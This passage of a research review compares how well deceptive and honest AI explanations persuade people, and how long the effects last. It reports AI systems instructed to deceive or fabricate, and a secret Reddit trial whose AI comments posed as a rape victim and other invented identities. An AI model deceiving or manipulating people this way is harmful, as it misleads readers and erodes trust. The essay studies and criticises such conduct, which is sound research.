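Honest persuasion would then have moved people by 18 points and deceptive persuasion by 10, although the reader gave both the same weight. The quizzes had the same imbalance in the opposite direction, which made deception look stronger.

When GPT-4o argued against theories that people were unsure about, belief fell by 22% of its starting level. Among the confident believers in the first 2024 experiment, it fell by 21%. On this measure, honest explanations worked no better on believers, whose belief fell by more points because it started higher. In log-odds, however, believers moved further (about 0.9 against 0.5). The two experiments used different models and different people, so neither comparison is exact.

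The 2024 experiments contained a small, accidental test of deception. In 1.2% of cases, the participant named a theory that is true, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra programme of mind-control experiments. The AI still had instructions to argue against it, which would make its case deceptive. Belief in these theories rose by 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the confidence interval runs from −39 to 52, too wide to show whether the conversations raised or lowered belief. The AI may also have told people they were right instead of arguing against them.

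### Political persuasion fades faster

In the British experiments on political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions again one month after they talked with GPT-4o. About 36% of the first conversation's immediate effect remained, and 42% of the second's. The first conversation had moved opinion by about nine points, so a little over three remained.

If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, only 13% to 18% of it would remain after two months, whereas the effect of the debunking conversations had not measurably shrunk after that time. Forgetting may not follow a constant rate, and most of the loss could have come in the first few days, but the difference is still large enough to need an explanation.

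One possible explanation is that people persuaded by a chatbot to support a policy will keep hearing arguments against it, while people who have given up a theory about the moon landings may rarely think about it again. Another is that the debunking AI addressed each person's own reasons for the belief, so those reasons no longer supported it. Nobody has varied these features while measuring how long the change lasted, and the experiments also differ in country, model and question.

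Costello and colleagues offer a third explanation. According to an influential theory in psychology, people who think carefully about an argument change their minds for longer than people who respond to surface cues, such as the speaker's confidence. The researchers take the two-month result as a sign that participants had thought carefully. But the political conversations were also full of facts and took about as long (nine minutes on average). If careful thought about evidence were enough to make a change permanent, more than 40% of the effects of those conversations should have survived.

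None of this shows that deceptive effects fade faster than honest ones. The political chatbots argued for positions that are neither true nor false, using a mix of accurate and inaccurate claims. The one-month survey followed the first experiment, but the group whose AI was told to fabricate was in the second.

### A follow-up after a false article

An experiment on election rumours comes closer, although its misinformation came from people. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed American voters in two waves. The first wave included 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election (WashU, 2026). They read a persuasive article promoting a false claim, such as one about election hacking. The researchers had adapted these articles from Breitbart, a right-wing news site.

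The false article raised confidence in the rumour by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had first read a neutral article about remote work. Confidence fell slightly among those who had first read a short AI-written "prebunk", which warns readers about a false claim and gives them accurate information before they see it. The groups differed by 0.55 points immediately afterwards and by less a week later.

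The difference between the groups could shrink over the week because the prebunk was wearing off or because the false article was. Suppose the prebunked group's confidence stayed the same, while the group that read the neutral article first lost half of its 0.43-point rise. The difference would shrink from 0.55 to about 0.34 points, even though the prebunk had not weakened. Comparing each group's confidence a week later with its confidence before reading anything would separate the two explanations. For the group that read the neutral article first, this comparison would also show directly how long a false article's influence lasts.

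### Debriefing gets in the way

The main experiments with deceptive AI explanations can't show how long the belief change lasts. Researchers who mislead people normally have to *debrief* them, which means telling them what was false and why the study used it. In the headline, quiz and conspiracy-promotion experiments, the researchers did this in the same session.

A survey a month after the debriefing would measure how well the correction worked. If belief had returned to normal, the effect of the deceptive explanation might have faded by itself, or the correction might have removed it. Studies of honest explanations don't have this problem. The debriefing in the 2024 debunking experiments only explained the limits of generative AI, and the university's ethics committee classed the work as minimal risk. Researchers could therefore leave the effect of the honest explanations uncorrected for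 two months.

In the available studies, researchers deliberately reversed the effects of deceptive persuasion but not those of honest persuasion, so the durability of the honest effects doesn't show that they outlast deceptive ones.

There are arguments that either honest or deceptive explanations should have the longer-lasting effect. Later experience should support true beliefs and contradict false ones. If so, deceptive effects will fade fastest on topics that come up often and barely at all on obscure ones. Someone who wrongly believes that flight recorders are black may go years without seeing one. A deceptive explanation can also dismiss contrary evidence in advance, for example by claiming that the fact-checkers are part of the plot.

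Researchers could randomly assign some participants to a debriefing on the same day and others to one a week later, after a second rating. A week of false belief about a harmless trivia question on flight recorders seems acceptable, and an ethics committee might well agree. Adding a third group that heard the honest explanation and a fourth that heard no explanation would let researchers test whether the effects of deceptive and honest explanations fade at the same rate. Participants would need to start near 50% confidence, or their ratings would again have more room to move in one direction than the other.

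Delaying the debriefing is much harder to justify for medical advice or claims about an election. A person who believes a false claim about a vaccine for a month may decide against having it, and a later apology doesn't undo that. Debriefing might also leave some of the false belief in place, since even the immediate correction in the conspiracy-promotion experiments didn't undo all of the damage. Participants who drop out before a delayed debriefing may never learn the truth unless the researchers can still reach them.

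A follow-up also needs many more participants than the original experiment. If 40% of an effect survives, detecting the remainder takes about six times as many people (1/0.4²). If a third of them also drop out, as in the two-month survey, about nine times as many are needed. Researchers would therefore have to deceive more people to measure a smaller effect, which an ethics committee would also have to weigh.

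Researchers could avoid deceiving anyone by studying people whom a chatbot has misled by accident. They could ask users to share recent answers, identify the mistaken ones and test what the users remember. But those users would differ in what they asked and how much they already knew, and researchers would have the same duty to correct any mistakes they found. The most practical experiments are therefore likely to involve harmless trivia, where false beliefs may last unusually long because people rarely encounter the answer again.

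## From the laboratory to ordinary use

Laboratory conditions can make all AI messages more or less persuasive, or they can change how deceptive messages compare with honest ones. The second effect matters more for the claim that deception persuades better. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, though some entries are little more than guesses.

| Feature of the experiments | Effects of AI messages, compared with ordinary use | Deception's effect relative to honesty's |
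|---|---|---|
| About half the messages were deceptive | Too small | Too small, if people notice |
| Researchers filtered the texts | Too large | Unknown |
| People had to read or chat | Too large | Unknown |
| Participants came from paid online panels | Unknown | Unknown |
| The quiz banned web searches | Too large | Probably too large |
| Some participants had a warning | Too small | Probably too small |
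| The adviser had no reputation | Unknown | Unknown |
| Little was at stake | Probably too large | Unknown |
| The models are out of date | Too small | Depends on what people already believe |

### Frequent deception, warnings and filtered texts

An AI adviser that misleads people half the time is a poor stand-in for a commercial chatbot. Its lies should persuade people less than those of a mostly honest assistant, but only if people find out about them. Danry and colleagues told participants about the deception only at the end. In the consent text, they said they would ask about "attitudes towards information and AI systems" and gave no hint that the AI might mislead anyone.

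Other participants had more warning. Quiz players knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful, and Costello and colleagues told participants on the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate. A warning should make people read more carefully, which probably weakens deceptive messages more than honest ones. Commercial chatbots often carry notices that they can make mistakes too, so this difference from ordinary use may be small.

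Danry and colleagues defend filtering GPT-3's explanations by arguing that anyone using a language model for propaganda or automated fact-checking would probably also select its best output. This assumption is realistic for a propaganda campaign but less so when someone asks a chatbot a question and gets a mistaken answer, because nobody has picked that answer for its quality.

### A guaranteed audience

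The experiments also made people pay attention. After each explanation, the MIT participants had to say whether they wanted to revise their rating, a prompt that ordinary readers don't get. Quiz players had to spend at least two minutes on each question.

The most persuasive conversations in the British political experiments were long and full of information. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose researchers worked on the experiments, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that it is unclear how far people will take part in such conversations voluntarily.

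Skimming wouldn't necessarily protect people from deception, because someone who reads only a chatbot's verdict still sees the false label. In the MIT experiment, labels accounted for most of the effect on people's beliefs.

### If people could look things up

The effect of the quiz's ban on web searches depends on when people would have searched. If players had looked up a random third of their answers and always found the truth, accuracy with deceptive Claude would have risen from 55% to about 70%, the level people working alone reached in the real quiz. But with the same searches, people working alone would have reached about 80%. Deception would still have lowered accuracy, by ten points instead of 15, and truthful advice would have raised it by eight instead of 12.

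Random checks therefore weaken both kinds of persuasion in the same proportion. Deceptive explanations lose more of their influence only if people check false advice more often than true advice. That seems likely when people partly know the answer, and less likely on an obscure topic. Many people won't check at all. In the experiment on obscure facts, most participants never clicked a source link, although the links were beside the answer.

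### Stakes, strangers and paid participants

Liu and colleagues point out that changing one's mind in a quiz is unlikely to have much social consequence, and that players had no particular reason to distrust their partner beyond the general notice. Someone who gives up a belief that all their friends share could face worse social consequences. But the most accurate players won money, which people rarely get for being right. Higher stakes might lead people to check an AI's reasons, or to rely on it more because they are afraid of getting the answer wrong on their own.

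The persuaders in the quiz and headline experiments were also strangers to the participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that text messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, such as between friends. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year might benefit in a similar way, or it might have lost that person's trust by making mistakes.

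Paid participants may report a change of mind to please the researchers. A September 2026 follow-up described in the same paper bears on this. In it, 2,782 people rated their political attitudes again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

The researchers argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain effects that last for months. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but a weaker one about the 11 points that faded, since people may have forgotten the arguments or may never have been fully persuaded.

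### Newer models

GPT-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 are all old models now. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI competed against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were stronger rivals than the quiz's human persuaders. The debaters chose the policy issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

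In a later round, 43 of the debaters returned after spending about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points, but the lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed. Its advantage may therefore be smaller in settings that favour short, slow exchanges.

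If newer models argue better for both true and false conclusions, the quiz understates the effects of both kinds of argument. Which effect grows more depends on what people already believe.

### Assistants with no orders to persuade

Most people who use chatbots aren't talking to one instructed to change their minds. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, studied the influence of assistants without such instructions. Of 4,088 Americans recruited through Prolific, about three-quarters discussed a policy topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest chatted about travel. The policy discussions covered 65 proposals on matters such as ranked-choice voting, taxes and how human-like chatbots should be.

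About 44% of participants who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political issues and 1.30 points on AI policy. These averages ignore the direction of change, so they include the random variation that appears when people answer the same question twice. The policy conversations shifted views significantly more than the travel conversations did, but Hewitt and colleagues describe the changes as modest compared with those in experiments that tell a model to persuade.

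People sent an average of 6.6 messages when only two were required, and 72% found the conversation enjoyable. Hewitt and colleagues take this as a sign that people might hold such conversations by choice. This partly answers AISI's doubt, though people who accept a paid task may be more willing to chat than people with something else to do.

To judge whether the influence was good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with earlier *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced material, discusses proposals in small groups and questions experts. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after chatbot conversations as after the polls (p = 0.02 for political issues, p = 0.01 for AI policy).

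The travel group showed no significant association, and Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the match. That is plausible, but the travel group was only about a third as large, so a real association would have been harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the groups would be stronger evidence.

A match with the polls also doesn't establish that the assistants' facts were right, and this experiment, like the other political ones, can't be used to compare deceptive explanations with honest ones. It does suggest that people's opinion of a model is a poor guide to its influence. Participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most qualities, including accuracy and enjoyment, yet all six models affected views by similar amounts.

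### Asking for real money

Whether people donate money is a better test of persuasion than their ratings on a scale, which cost them nothing. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and came from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

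| Persuader | Extra donation per person, compared with the unrelated conversation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Professional canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

Claude raised 14.7p more per person than the canvassers. Slightly more people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and detected no difference between the two groups.

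The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to type each message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared answers. The money was also a small windfall from the researchers, and giving away part of it is a real choice but much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

Claude had instructions to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. The paper's main text doesn't report how accurate Claude's claims were in these conversations, so the extra money could have come from true claims, false ones or a mixture. The experiment shows that AI persuasion can change behaviour, but not that deception changes it more than honesty does.

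In the paper's political conversations, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. People seemed largely unable to tell the difference, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The researchers didn't assign false claims at random, so this is weak evidence about cause, but it fits the results of the British political experiments.

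### The secret trial on Reddit

A trial on Reddit removed many of the artificial features of laboratory studies by not telling people that they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state a view, invite others to argue against it, and can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. These readers had chosen to be there, could look anything up, and had no warning that they might be talking to an AI.

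PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the AI posts were three to six times as persuasive as those by humans. This may exaggerate AI's advantage, because ordinary users reply when they feel like it and may write only a line, whereas the researchers generated sixteen candidate replies for each post and had a language model choose the best. The result comes from a preliminary draft that the researchers took down after the backlash. People who ask for opposing arguments may also be easier to persuade than most.

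*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. In 42.9% of them, the AI falsely claimed a personal identity or experience. About three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research reports.

A false identity is invented evidence. A reader who believes a comment about abuse comes from a trauma counsellor has an extra reason to accept it. But the false identity doesn't make the comment a deceptive explanation as defined earlier, since the comment's conclusion may be true or a matter of opinion. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text, so their figures can't show whether comments with false identities received more deltas than the others.

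Critics objected mainly that nobody had consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had also harmed the forum, because its users could no longer trust that they were debating other people.

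The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the study would not have been feasible with disclosure, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university formally warned the lead researcher. When the moderators asked the university to block publication, it replied that it had no power to do so, and that the study's risks were minimal and its insights important. Reddit responded with "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

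The argument against disclosure is partly right, because telling people that an AI wrote the comments changes the experiment. But the researchers could have asked the moderators first. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who ask, though they might well have refused this design. They contrasted it with work by OpenAI, which had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on its users. That method is far less intrusive, but it can't measure whether an AI's reply changes the mind of the person who wrote the post.

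### Cases outside experiments

Courts have recorded cases in which people relied on a chatbot's false answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who bought tickets because its website chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the correct policy.

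In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an American judge fined lawyers who had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was that it was.

Nobody appears to have told either chatbot to mislead, so these explanations were mistaken rather than deceptive. Danry and colleagues mention other mistakes, such as search engines whose language models recommended adding glue to pizza cheese and bathing with a toaster, but they don't report that anyone followed the advice. They also describe AI-generated videos for children that give false scientific explanations, such as the claim that the ancient Egyptians used pyramids to generate electricity. Some of these videos have millions of views, but that doesn't show how many children believed them.

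Cases like these show that people sometimes act on false explanations from an AI, but not that false explanations persuade more than true ones, because hardly anyone reports having followed good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 explanations, 1% of them false, and people act on 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. They will act on 8,910 true explanations and 60 false ones. If only those 60 lead to complaints, the record will contain only false explanations that people acted on, even though the true ones persuaded people more often.

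Counting more cases doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues mention collections with over 3,000 reports of AI harms, but these include cyberattacks, wage theft and autonomous weapons as well as misinformation. The collections also don't record how many conversations ended without harm, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

### How often assistants mislead people

Experiments have measured error rates, such as GPT-3.5's 22% on Wikipedia claims, but only for unusual tasks. An ordinary user might ask for help with an email, where there may be nothing to get wrong, or ask about a rare disease, where mistakes may be much more common.

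Deliberate deception is even harder to count. When AISI's political study appeared in *Science*, the institute had found little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* now cites reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations that use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Those reports show that this happens, but not how often the AI argues for something false or how many people it convinces.

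A useful estimate would need a random sample of real conversations, with fact-checks of the AI's explanations and a record of what users did next. Chatbot companies hold the conversations, but these often contain private information, and users mostly act on the answers after they close the chat.
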